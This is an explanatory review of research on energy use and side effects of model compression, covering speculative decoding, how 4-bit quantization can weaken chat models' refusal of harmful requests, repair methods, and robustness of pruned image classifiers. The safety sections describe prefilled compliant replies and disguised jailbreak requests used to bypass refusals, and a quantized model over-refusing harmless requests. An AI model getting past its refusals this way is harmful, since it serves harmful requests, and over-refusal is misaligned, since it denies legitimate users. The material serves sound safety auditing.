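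The baseline runs also confirm that having few active parameters does not guarantee low energy use. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B used the most energy of the three models, about 2.5 times as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the text questions. The reason may be gaps between small GPU programs, like the gaps Ma and colleagues removed, but El Kady and colleagues did not test for them, and the models differ in other ways.

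The INT8 result is specific to this library and GPU. Liu and colleagues measured a large saving with different software when they ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on an Nvidia RTX 3090. They used TensorRT, which compiles a model into programs that use the GPU's built-in 8-bit arithmetic. Switching from 16-bit numbers to INT8 cut energy from 0.647 to 0.297 watt-hours and the time for 100 images from 58.7 to 33.3 milliseconds.

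The energy saved by using 8-bit integers (INT8) depends on the baseline. ResNet-18 used 0.206 watt-hours with INT8 in TensorRT, about half as much as with 16-bit numbers in TensorRT. But it used only 0.154 watt-hours with 16-bit numbers in PyTorch, a general-purpose framework. Switching from that PyTorch configuration to INT8 in TensorRT would therefore have raised energy use by about a third.

The same benchmark reports an even larger INT8 saving for a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but this result is doubtful. Energy fell 28-fold while throughput rose only 2.4-fold, so average power would have had to fall about 12-fold for the same amount of work. For FP8, an 8-bit format that the H100 supports directly, Singh and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of up to 4.6 times the throughput of an A100 using 16-bit numbers. They attribute roughly a factor of two to the newer chip. The figure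 also doesn't include power, so it can't be used to calculate how much energy FP8 saves.

### Faster runs at higher power

Running time was the best proxy for energy use in the tests of small image classifiers, but it fails when a change raises power enough to outweigh the time saved. In the last two rows of the table, larger batches cut running time by 23.1% but raised average power by about 50%, so energy use rose by 15.3%. The usual measures showed no problem, since the model finished sooner with almost the same accuracy. In the five other combinations of model and benchmark, larger batches cut energy use by 20% to 78%. The 78% saving came from the same model on text questions, so a test on text alone would have missed the increase on images.

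A faster software framework can use more energy per image. Singh and colleagues analysed measurements by Ratul and colleagues, who ran three image classifiers in up to five frameworks on a Jetson AGX Orin. For Swin-T, a small Swin Transformer, TensorRT was the fastest framework, taking 3.95 milliseconds per image compared with 5.28 for Apache TVM. But TensorRT drew 27.4 watts, compared with 16.0 for TVM. Multiplying power by time gives 0.108 joules per image for TensorRT and 0.085 for TVM, so TVM used about a fifth less energy. The model was also more accurate in TVM, at 77.8% compared with 75.7% in TensorRT.

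For a larger classifier, ResNet-152, the fastest framework did use the least energy. TensorRT drew 28.3 watts, the most of the five frameworks, but took only 2.28 milliseconds and 0.065 joules per image. ONNX Runtime drew the least power, 14.2 watts, but took 285.5 milliseconds and about 4 joules, 62 times as much energy as TensorRT.

These energy figures are estimates, because Singh and colleagues multiplied average power by average latency instead of measuring the energy of each run. The figures are also for processing one image at a time. When the device was given as many images as it could handle, PyTorch classified 932 images a second with ResNet-152 and TensorRT classified 652, so the ranking by energy might change under heavy load.

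### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by adding work. In the simplest version, where the model always picks the most probable next token, it proceeds as follows:

1. A drafter, which may be a small model or an extra layer attached to the large one, proposes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model processes all four in one pass, reading its weights once, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
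3. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the large model's choice, discards the rest and adds the large model's own next token.
4. The drafter continues from there.

If the first two drafted tokens match, the pass produces three tokens for one reading of the weights. If none match, it produces one token, as it would have without a drafter, and the work on the draft is wasted.

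For a single user, this waste has little effect because the GPU's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data loads. Ma and colleagues tested five drafting methods on 11 models, using H100 and H200 GPUs and code-generation prompts. With one request at a time, the best method for each model cut decode energy by a median of 54%. The fastest method for each model generated tokens 1.3 to 4.3 times as quickly as decoding without drafting.

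A large batch leaves less idle capacity. Decoding one token takes about one operation per byte of weights, so a pass over *n* tokens takes about *n* operations per byte. On the H100 in these tests, arithmetic became the limit at about 316 operations per byte. A batch of 32 requests without drafting performs about 32. If the large model checks 16 tokens for each request, the figure rises to 512, and every rejected token then takes up time and energy that the GPU could have spent on useful ones. Checking only four tokens per request keeps the figure at 128, below the limit.

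In batches of 64 requests, the best speculative decoding method for each model still saved between 15% and 52% of decode energy, but several others increased it. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, decoding with a drafter that had the large model check 16 tokens per request used more energy than decoding without one. Drafting by looking for repeated phrases in the recent text, which needs no extra model, raised energy use on all but one of the models tested at that batch size. On models with several drafters, the one that saved the most energy for a single user was often not the best choice for a large batch.

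A drafter can reduce the time per token and still increase energy use. Suppose it cuts the time per token by 10% but raises the GPU's power from 500 to 600 watts. Each token then takes 8% more energy. Ma and colleagues conclude that when a batch is large enough for drafting to increase net energy use, meeting a tighter latency target with a drafter requires that extra energy. With a well-chosen drafter, meeting the latency target and saving energy were usually compatible. Under a target of 25 milliseconds per token, the best configuration with drafting used 18% to 69% less energy than the best one without it on ten of the 11 models. The remaining model could not meet the target without a drafter.

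Whether a drafter is well chosen depends on what users write. The large model accepted an average of 5.9 tokens per pass from Qwen3-Coder's drafter on code, but only 2 to 3 on conversation. At 64 requests, the same drafter saved 51% of decode energy on code but increased energy use on conversation. Drafters also did worse in Romansh, a language with few speakers, than in English. On two mixture-of-experts models, every drafter tested in Romansh raised energy use even for a single user.

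The apparent saving also depends on how efficiently the baseline runs. For a single user, drafting seemed to cut Qwen3-Coder's energy use by 71% without CUDA graphs, but by 32% with them. Drafting produces several tokens per pass, which removed many of the gaps between GPU programs, but CUDA graphs remove those gaps anyway.

Using a drafter can also remove the energy savings from a lower clock speed. On an H200 running Qwen3-8B without a drafter, locking the clock at 1,500 megahertz saved 4% to 11% of the energy per token and reduced throughput by 3% to 7%. With a drafter and at least 16 requests, the same lock saved no energy. The extra arithmetic raised the power draw so much that the GPU's default power limit was already holding the clock at 1,450 to 1,700 megahertz. That limit has no effect on lighter decode work.

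## Compressed language models and refusal of harmful requests

Many of the models that run on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies of a larger original, often made by someone other than the developer. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable. Capability checks do not test whether it still refuses the harmful requests that the original refused.

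### How rounding can change a refusal

Four bits can represent 16 values. In the simplest method, the software divides the weights into groups, for example of 64, and spreads the 16 values evenly from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding of a weight *w* as

*Q*(*w*) = *s* · round((*w* − *z*)/*s*) + *z*

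Here *s* is the step between neighbouring values and *z* is an offset, which can be the lowest value in the group. If the weights in a group run from −0.40 to 0.35, the step is 0.05 and the offset is −0.40. Three of its weights then change as follows:

| Original weight | (*w* − *z*)/*s* | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 10.74 | 11 | 0.15 | +0.013 |
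| −0.212 | 3.76 | 4 | −0.20 | +0.012 |
| 0.031 | 8.62 | 9 | 0.05 | +0.019 |

How much rounding changes the model's output depends on the input. With inputs of 1, 1 and −1, the errors in the three weights nearly cancel, and the weighted sum changes by only 0.006. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, it changes by 0.094, about 16 times as much. Rounding can therefore disturb the model's response to a particular kind of request while barely changing its output for most text.

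More advanced methods try to keep the reconstruction error small. This is the squared difference between the outputs of a layer in the original model and the same layer after rounding, averaged over sample text called calibration data. Wee and colleagues, for instance, used 128 passages from Wikipedia articles. Such text contains few harmful requests, so errors on them hardly affect the average. Suppose one passage in a thousand involves a refusal. A rounding that increases the error on that passage tenfold and reduces it by 2% on the other 999 lowers the average by about 1%, so the method would select it.

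Adding harmful requests to the calibration data would not fully solve the problem, because reconstruction error measures the size of a change, not its consequences. Suppose the original model gives a score of 2.10 to a first word that begins a refusal and 2.00 to one that begins a helpful answer. One rounding lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, for a total squared error of 0.0072. Another raises both by 0.30, for a total of 0.18. The first rounding's error is 25 times smaller, but it makes the model comply, while the second preserves the refusal. Kaya cites research showing that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so changing one of them can alter everything that follows.

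### Text quality as a proxy for safety

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good text quality can justify skipping a safety test. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, from six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Most were GGUF files, which people use to run models on their own computers, at seven levels of precision. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of rounding weights to 4 bits. Kadadekar measured text quality with three scores, including BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference text. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

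Kadadekar classed a combination as a hidden danger if quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (GGUF, about 3 bits) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
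| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (GGUF, about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

An operator who tested safety only if quality had dropped would probably have approved all nine combinations, seven of which are among the 11 that use AWQ or GPTQ. A smaller Qwen2.5 model lost quality and refused fewer harmful requests under both methods, but a quality test would have flagged it.

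Formats with a similar number of bits gave very different results. None of the six models in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, showed a hidden loss, and an AI judge's count of their refusals changed by at most 2.7 points. The judge's count changed by up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 points for GPTQ, both of which also store weights in 4 bits.

Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality score and each safety score across the formats of each model. For every pair of scores, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. Each correlation rests on only a few formats, so some of the signs may be due to chance. But quality scores would be an unreliable proxy for safety scores whether the correlations change sign between models or are all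 close to zero.

The evidence that losses occurred is stronger than the evidence of how large they were. For one combination, the refusal rate measured by the AI judge differed by 65 points from the rate measured by a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. The largest change the judge found for any model in Q3_K_S was 8.2 points, which would put Llama 3.2 1B in that format below the 10-point threshold. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90% of 11,470 replies, and Kadadekar reports that using its labels would not have changed any of the classifications. However, no people checked the labels, and two AI judges can make the same mistakes. The study was also done by one independent researcher and used only single-message prompts in English.

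Kadadekar looked for a warning sign that might reduce how much safety testing is needed. Models that lost refusals also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on such changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, while clearing 23 of the 45 compressed combinations. Kadadekar set the score's weights and thresholds on the same data, so it may work less well elsewhere. Calculating the score also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, so an operator would mainly save the work of judging them.

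### Testing whether the rounding error is the cause

Any disturbance of a model's weights as large as 4-bit rounding might change its refusals, whatever the pattern. Kaya tested this possibility on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each, recording the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data. In every comparison, the original and the compressed copy answered the same prompts.

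The study used two settings. In the first, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue, to measure how easily someone could bypass the model's refusal. In the second, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 harmful requests disguised in the style of real jailbreaks. An AI judge then decided whether each reply complied with the request.

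As a control, Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals. In the first setting, 65% to 93% of the copies' replies were worded differently from the originals', and the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. But nearly as many verdicts changed toward compliance as away from it, so the overall rate moved by no more than 1.2 points. Finding a few prompts that only the compressed model answers is therefore not enough to show that compression weakened refusal.

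Compression to 4 bits made one of the three models more likely to comply with harmful requests and another less likely. When given the start of a reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in this setting, but when it wrote the whole reply itself, it complied with 34.8% of the disguised requests, compared with 45.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

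In an exploratory test, Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so its drop in compliance with harmful requests does not mean that it became better at recognising harm. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this increase in refusals, which affects legitimate users.

Kaya then changed the original weights in ways that imitate rounding error but are not quantization. One version reversed the error in every weight that quantization affects, one halved it and one doubled it. For the weight that rounding moves from 0.137 to 0.15, these changes give 0.124, 0.1435 and 0.163 respectively. Kaya made six more versions with random errors of the same overall size, three by shuffling the real errors within each group and three by drawing new errors.

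| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Reversing the rounding errors changed the sign of the estimated effect in both models. Neither reversed estimate is statistically significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the estimate for the real error. Behaviour also changed roughly in proportion to the size of the error, from reversed to doubled. This is strong evidence that the direction of the change depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors. If any disturbance of this size made Qwen comply more often, the reversed error should have done so too.

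The evidence is weaker for Llama. Its three shuffled versions complied almost 5 points less often on average, about half the real effect, while the three versions with newly drawn errors complied slightly more often. Some of Llama's change may therefore come from something other than the exact arrangement of the errors.

With half the rounding error, Llama already complied with harmful requests 5.8 percentage points less often, but the probability it assigned to ordinary replies had barely changed. A standard check of text prediction would probably have missed the change in compliance. Conversely, MXFP4 damaged text prediction more than any other 4-bit format in the main comparison, in all three models, but it did not significantly change how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply.

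Measurements of a model's internal activity have not reliably predicted the loss of refusals either. Earlier research traced refusal largely to one direction in that activity. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved both affected models along this direction as expected, but some copies that moved almost as far behaved normally. Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

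Like Kadadekar's study, Kaya's has a single author and covers only small models. The registered plan was in a private repository, so readers cannot check its dates. Kaya was also the only person who labelled replies by hand, but did so without seeing which model had written them. These labels confirmed the direction of Qwen's change but put it at 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error. Much of the gap comes from replies that the test cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, whereas the judge tended to do so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself.

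### Why audits disagree

The two studies conflict on Llama 3.2 3B. With GPTQ, Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 21 points, while Kaya found that compliance fell by 5.2 points. With AWQ, Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change. Kaya used disguised requests, and the two researchers compressed the model separately, so their rounding errors probably differed too. Both found little change with Q4_K_M. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

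The best method for one model can be the worst for another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four methods on two models, using 1,067 prompts chosen because a model would probably decline them. An AI judge rated the following shares of replies as safe:

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
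|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Using more bits did not always make replies safer, since Llama gave safer replies with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QuIP#. Kaya reports that a larger version of this audit, with 66 quantized variants, also found no method that was consistently safest.

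The example texts used during quantization can matter more than the number of bits. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that train the model on examples while compressing it. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 0.3% before quantization. With harmless examples, it rose to between 17% and 42% at 4 bits, depending on the method. With ten examples of the model answering harmful requests, it rose to between 71% and 85%.

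These figures combine the effects of rounding and training. When the training examples were harmless, the 8-bit versions were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, at 15% to 42%. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit versions should have been much safer. Training is a more likely cause, because earlier research had shown that even a little further training can weaken a model's refusals. An operator who uses such a method should check the training examples as carefully as the number format.

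The result also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues tested AWQ, which involved no such training, under six settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Under one setting, the 4-bit copy of Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 42.4%, compared with 25.1% for the original, so AWQ added about 17 points. Chen and colleagues instead compare the 42.4% with the original's 0.3% on a different test, which makes the increase look like 42 points. Across the six settings, the increase ranged from 4.5 to 17.3 points. The 8-bit copy showed increases of 3 to 16 points, which are hard to reconcile with the small changes in Kaya's 8-bit controls. The two studies used different models and tests, so the cause of this difference is unknown.

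The choice of judge can also change the apparent size of an effect. Kharinaev and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time, but for Llama with 2-bit QuIP#, it rated 84.3% of replies as safe and the reviewers only 78.8%. The reviewers had a separate category for gibberish and repeated text, which accounted for 6.3% of that model's replies. Such text is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so it raises the safety score if a judge only checks for harm.

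A model can recognise the safe option in a list and still help with a harmful request, so some safety tests do not measure refusal. SafetyBench, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about what is safe or ethical. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama 3.1 8B and to a copy deliberately altered to remove its ability to refuse. Both scored 73.9% overall, and the altered copy did much better than the original on questions about illegal activities. On the study's own prompts, however, 93.1% of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 63.3% of the altered copy's.

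### Repairs and their costs

Chen and colleagues' repair, also called Q-resafe, trains the compressed model to answer like the original. It gives both models the same prompts and marks the original's reply as the better one. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by how sensitive the model's prediction error is to it, and treats the highest-scoring weights as the most important for safety. Training adjusts only these weights, raising the probability of the original's replies relative to the compressed model's own. The adjusted weights stay in the low-precision format, so the repaired model should need no more computing resources to run.

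Updating fewer weights makes the repair cheaper but less effective, as a test on a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B showed:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 hours |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 hours |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 hours |
| None | 42.2% | – |

At the default setting of 60%, the repaired model's attack success rate comes close to the original's 0.3%. The repaired model also scored higher than the unrepaired copy on a test of general helpfulness. The repair worked less well when the example data contained harmful replies, leaving Llama's attack success rate about 13 percentage points above the original's.

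For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a version of the repair that needs no training. It keeps the weights most important for safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. This reduced the attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost the same as the original model's rate in that test. But it loses part of the memory saving. Keeping 10% of the weights at 16 bits raises the average from 4 bits per weight to 5.2, and keeping 60% raises it to 11.2. Since decode is usually memory-bound, this version could also lose much of the saving in time and energy.

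Wee and colleagues argue that protecting safety while choosing how to round is better than repairing the model afterwards. Their method, called alignment-aware quantization in an earlier version of the work, builds on a common technique that multiplies a layer's weights by a matrix and its inputs by the matrix's inverse before rounding. The two cancel, so the original model's output stays the same, but a well-chosen matrix makes the numbers easier to round.

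Standard methods choose the matrix to keep the compressed model's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second aim, which is to keep it away from the output of the pre-trained model, an earlier version that has not yet had safety training. They minimise

*L* = *D*(chat model, compressed model) − 0.75 · *D*(pre-trained model, compressed model)

where *D* measures how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. The first term uses the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most probable. The second uses the 500 tokens on which the chat model and the pre-trained model differ most, because those differences are where safety training is most likely to show.

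The method needs no special safety data, but the operator needs access to the pre-trained version of the model as well as the chat version. Preparing Llama 2 7B took about 26 minutes on one A100, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the standard method it builds on. The software merges the matrices into the weights before use, so the method adds no delay when the model answers.

In the main test, Wee and colleagues stored both the weights and the inputs to each layer in 4 bits. The SafetyBench score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.6% to 57.5% with OSTQuant but only to 60.1% with their method, and average accuracy on 11 other tasks was about the same for both. On Qwen2 7B, the gain over OSTQuant was 0.3 points. These results show that the method preserves some knowledge about safety, but they are weak evidence about refusal, which SafetyBench does not measure.

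Companies often train a chat model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even before compression. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore them. The method first trains a simple classifier on a safe model to separate the internal activity caused by harmful requests from that caused by harmless ones. When it quantizes the retrained model, it keeps the activity for harmless requests close to its previous values and pushes the activity for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the classifier's dividing line. This should make the model more likely to recognise harmful requests and refuse them.

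Tan and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B on data containing up to 20% harmful examples and then tested it on harmful requests. With 20% harmful examples, Q-realign cut the share of harmful replies from 51.0% to 11.0% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by only about half a point. Q-realign took less than 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a GPU sold for home computers. The tests used 8-bit numbers, which halve the memory a 16-bit model needs, whereas 4-bit numbers would cut it to a quarter. The harmful training data had caused the loss of refusals, so the tests do not show whether Q-realign could repair damage done by 4-bit rounding. A knowledge test also does not measure whether the repaired model had started refusing harmless requests, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did.

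### Evidence on larger models

None of these studies reports refusal tests on a quantized model with more than 13 billion weights, so they provide no direct evidence about frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to frontier models or those with 13 or 70 billion weights.

Losses may be smaller in larger models, but the evidence is limited. In Kadadekar's results, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal by about three times as many points in the Llama model with 1 billion weights as in the one with 3 billion. Kaya also cites a study of 2-bit copies in which failures were concentrated in the smallest models. Two Llama models are too few to establish a trend, and the 8-billion-weight Llama in Kharinaev and colleagues' audit still lost almost 9 points of safety with one 4-bit method.

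Outside researchers can rarely test how compression affects refusals in models that companies offer only as online services. They would need to send the same prompts to the original and compressed versions, and usually only the company has both.

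## Compressed models under altered inputs and hardware faults

Compressed image classifiers and other small networks can keep their ordinary accuracy but become less robust, much as some language models lose refusals when quantized. Robustness here covers three separate abilities. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered, usually by changes too small for a person to notice. Natural robustness is how well a model performs under variation that no attacker caused, such as blur, poor light or faces from a group that is rare in the training data. Fault tolerance is how well a model works when the hardware stores or computes some numbers wrongly.

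Training a model to resist attacks can make it less reliable under other changes to its input. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, He and Chen (2026) trained one version of the image classifier ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs of faces and another on images altered to mislead it, a common defence called adversarial training. They tested both on 100 photographs and generated variations of each, such as a stronger smile. The ordinary version classified at least 99.9% of the variations correctly for 66 of the 100 photographs, while the adversarially trained version did so for 12.

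### Why a concentrated network is easier to attack

A network is easiest to prune when a few of its parts contribute most of its output. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that this concentration also helps attackers.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. Suppose one layer stretches four directions by 1 each, and another stretches one direction by 1.9 and the other three by 0.36. The squares of the four numbers add up to 4 in both cases, so the layers have the same overall size. Both layers also produce equally large outputs from an ordinary input that is spread evenly over the four directions. But an attacker can put the whole alteration into the direction that the second layer stretches most, which makes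 the alteration 1.9 times as large. If the next layer also stretches that direction by 1.9, the factor becomes 3.6.

Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a limit on the largest stretch, *σ*₁:

*σ*₁ ≤ (1 − *ε*)/(1 − *β*) · (√*h*/*k*) · ‖*W*‖

Here ‖*W*‖ is the overall size of the layer (2 in the example), *h* is the number of directions and *k* is the number that count as dominant. *ε* is the share of the total stretch outside the dominant directions, and *β* measures how unequal the dominant directions are, with the weakest stretch equal to (1 − *β*) times the strongest. For the even layer, *k* is 4 and both *ε* and *β* are 0, so the limit is 1, which is exact. For the concentrated layer, *k* is 1 and *ε* is 0.36, so the limit is about 2.5, above the true value of 1.9. Concentrating the same overall size in fewer directions therefore raises the limit. A similar formula covers networks in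 which a few neurons dominate.

Multiplying the limits for all the layers, with a correction for how well their strong directions line up, gives a limit *L* for most of the network. For a classifier with two classes and a standard error measure, the result is

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + *δ* · *L* · ‖*C*‖

where *δ* is the size of the attack and ‖*C*‖ is the size of the final layer. This is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that a network is easy to attack.

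However, the experiments support the argument. In a set of small networks, the limit correlated at 0.947 with the measured gap between ordinary error and error under attack. Barsbey and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, pushing it towards fewer dominant directions while holding its overall size fixed. As concentration increased, accuracy under attack fell and the attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions, as the theory predicts. Accuracy under attack also fell as concentration increased in ResNet-18, a Vision Transformer and CLIP, which matches images with text. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall but did not remove the effect.

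Most of these comparisons involve networks that are easy to prune but have not yet been pruned. Barsbey and colleagues pruned two versions of ResNet-18. The ordinary version was more accurate at first, both with and without attacks, but the version trained to be compressible lost less accuracy under heavy pruning and became the more accurate of the two. An operator who has to prune heavily may still be better off with a network trained to be compressible.

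### Pruning or rounding an existing network

Compressing a network after training does not always affect its resistance to attack. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested decoders that use electrical signals from the scalp to work out which of four movements a person is imagining. They altered the signals slightly in 20 steps, each in the direction that most increased the decoder's error. The table shows the results for a decoder called EEGNet:

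| Version of EEGNet | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit original | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Pruning half the weights or rounding them to 8 bits made almost no difference. A second decoder, ShallowConvNet, stayed at about 42% accuracy under attack in all three versions tested. The last row shows that a robustness score can mislead. With 70% of its weights pruned, EEGNet had the highest accuracy under attack, only two points below its accuracy without one, but even without an attack it did little better than guessing among four movements.

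These results are compatible with the theory. Rehman and Shafique removed the smallest individual weights across the network, which does not necessarily make its output depend on only a few neurons or directions. Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight only slightly. Rehman and Shafique make no claim about pruning whole neurons. Other studies of pruning conflict more directly. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) cite one study in which heavy pruning of small weights reduced adversarial robustness and another in which pruning whole structures improved it. They suggest that the outcome depends on what engineers prune, when they prune it and how they trained the network.

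Compression also did little to protect EEGNet from an attacker who had only the original model. Input alterations designed on the 32-bit original kept about 96% of their effect on the half-pruned version and 99% on the 8-bit version. Keeping the compressed model secret is therefore a weak defence if the original is public.

On a small Jetson Orin Nano computer, the 8-bit version of EEGNet took 2.09 times as long as the original at almost the same power, so it used about twice the energy. The software still ran part of the network in 32 bits and had to convert numbers between formats, which probably explains the delay. The 8-bit version of ShallowConvNet took 26% less time than the original and drew 21% less power, so it used about 42% less energy.

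### Training for compactness and robustness together

Pruning can improve robustness when training prepares the network for it. CACTUS, the method in *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025), makes a pruned copy of the network for every batch of training images. It measures the errors of the full network and the copy, both on ordinary images and under possible attacks, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error.

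Xu and Singh measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which a program can prove that no alteration within a set limit changes the model's correct answer. The table gives results for small colour photographs, with limits on the change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. SABR is a training method designed for certified accuracy but not for compression.

| Largest change | Training method | Full network | 70% of weights pruned |
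|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SABR | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| 2 | CACTUS | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| 8 | SABR | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| 8 | CACTUS | 34.8% | 32.5% |

With the smaller limit on attack size, pruning raised the CACTUS network's certified accuracy by 2.8 points and its ordinary accuracy by one point. The SABR network lost 5.5 points of certified accuracy under the same pruning, so the effect depended on how the network was trained. The CACTUS gain disappeared with the larger limit, and certified accuracy stayed at about 62% when Xu and Singh removed whole structures instead of individual weights. Some of the gain may reflect an easier proof rather than a more robust network, since a network with fewer weights can be easier to analyse.

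For quantization, CACTUS looks for the small change to the weights that does the most damage and trains the network to withstand it. With the larger limit, switching to 8-bit numbers cut the CACTUS network's certified accuracy from 32.7% to 28.8% and the SABR network's from 35.1% to 1.1%, although the SABR network still classified 42% of unaltered images correctly. The SABR result needs checking, because even 16-bit numbers cut that network's certified accuracy to 12.1%. Rounding to 16 bits normally changes the numbers too little to do such damage, so part of the loss may come from how the test converted the network.

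Training took 416 minutes with the pruning version of CACTUS and 365 with the quantization version, compared with 296 for SABR. Both versions also lower the full network's certified accuracy, by 0.4 points for pruning and 2.5 for quantization at the larger limit. Xu and Singh do not report energy use. The pruning in the table removes weights scattered through the network, and many chips still fetch and multiply the resulting zeros, so removing 70% of the weights may save little energy.

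He and Chen's method, C-SAM, aims at natural robustness. It first trains the full network, then gives each weight a score between 0 and 1 for how much it should count. While searching for good scores, it varies them at random and penalises any change in the network's predictions. It also penalises different predictions for a photograph and its generated variation. Finally, it removes the weights with the lowest scores and retrains the rest. The table shows the share of 100 face photographs on which each network was reliably correct, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets:

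| Network | Unpruned | Half pruned, smallest weights first | Half pruned with C-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 33% (71.9%) | 6% (33.9%) | 44% (68.0%) |
| GoogLeNet | 22% (67.2%) | 7% (44.1%) | 49% (70.9%) |
| ResNet-18 | 66% (83.0%) | 54% (82.5%) | 74% (79.1%) |

The networks pruned with C-SAM beat the unpruned ones, but the middle column shows that pruning alone was harmful. The benefit came from training directly for stable answers, and in two of the three networks it came with a loss of about four points of ordinary accuracy. With only 100 photographs, chance could explain the smaller gains, and the lead for ResNet-18 shrinks to 3 points when both versions train on a larger set of variations. On a test of general image corruptions, the half-pruned ResNet-18 was less robust than the unpruned one, scoring 60% against 80% with the smaller training set and 82% against 86% with the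 larger one. These results are also averages over all the images, so they could hide a loss on kinds of faces that are rare in the training data.

### Lowering the voltage until bits flip

Lowering a chip's clock speed doesn't change the results of its calculations, but lowering its voltage too far causes errors. *GAVINA* (2025), a chip design study, defines undervolting as lowering the supply voltage without slowing the clock and accepting some errors. Switching power depends on the square of the voltage, so a 10% cut in voltage reduces switching power by about 19%. Below a certain voltage, some memory cells no longer hold their bits reliably. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which cells fail first, so each chip has its own pattern of errors.

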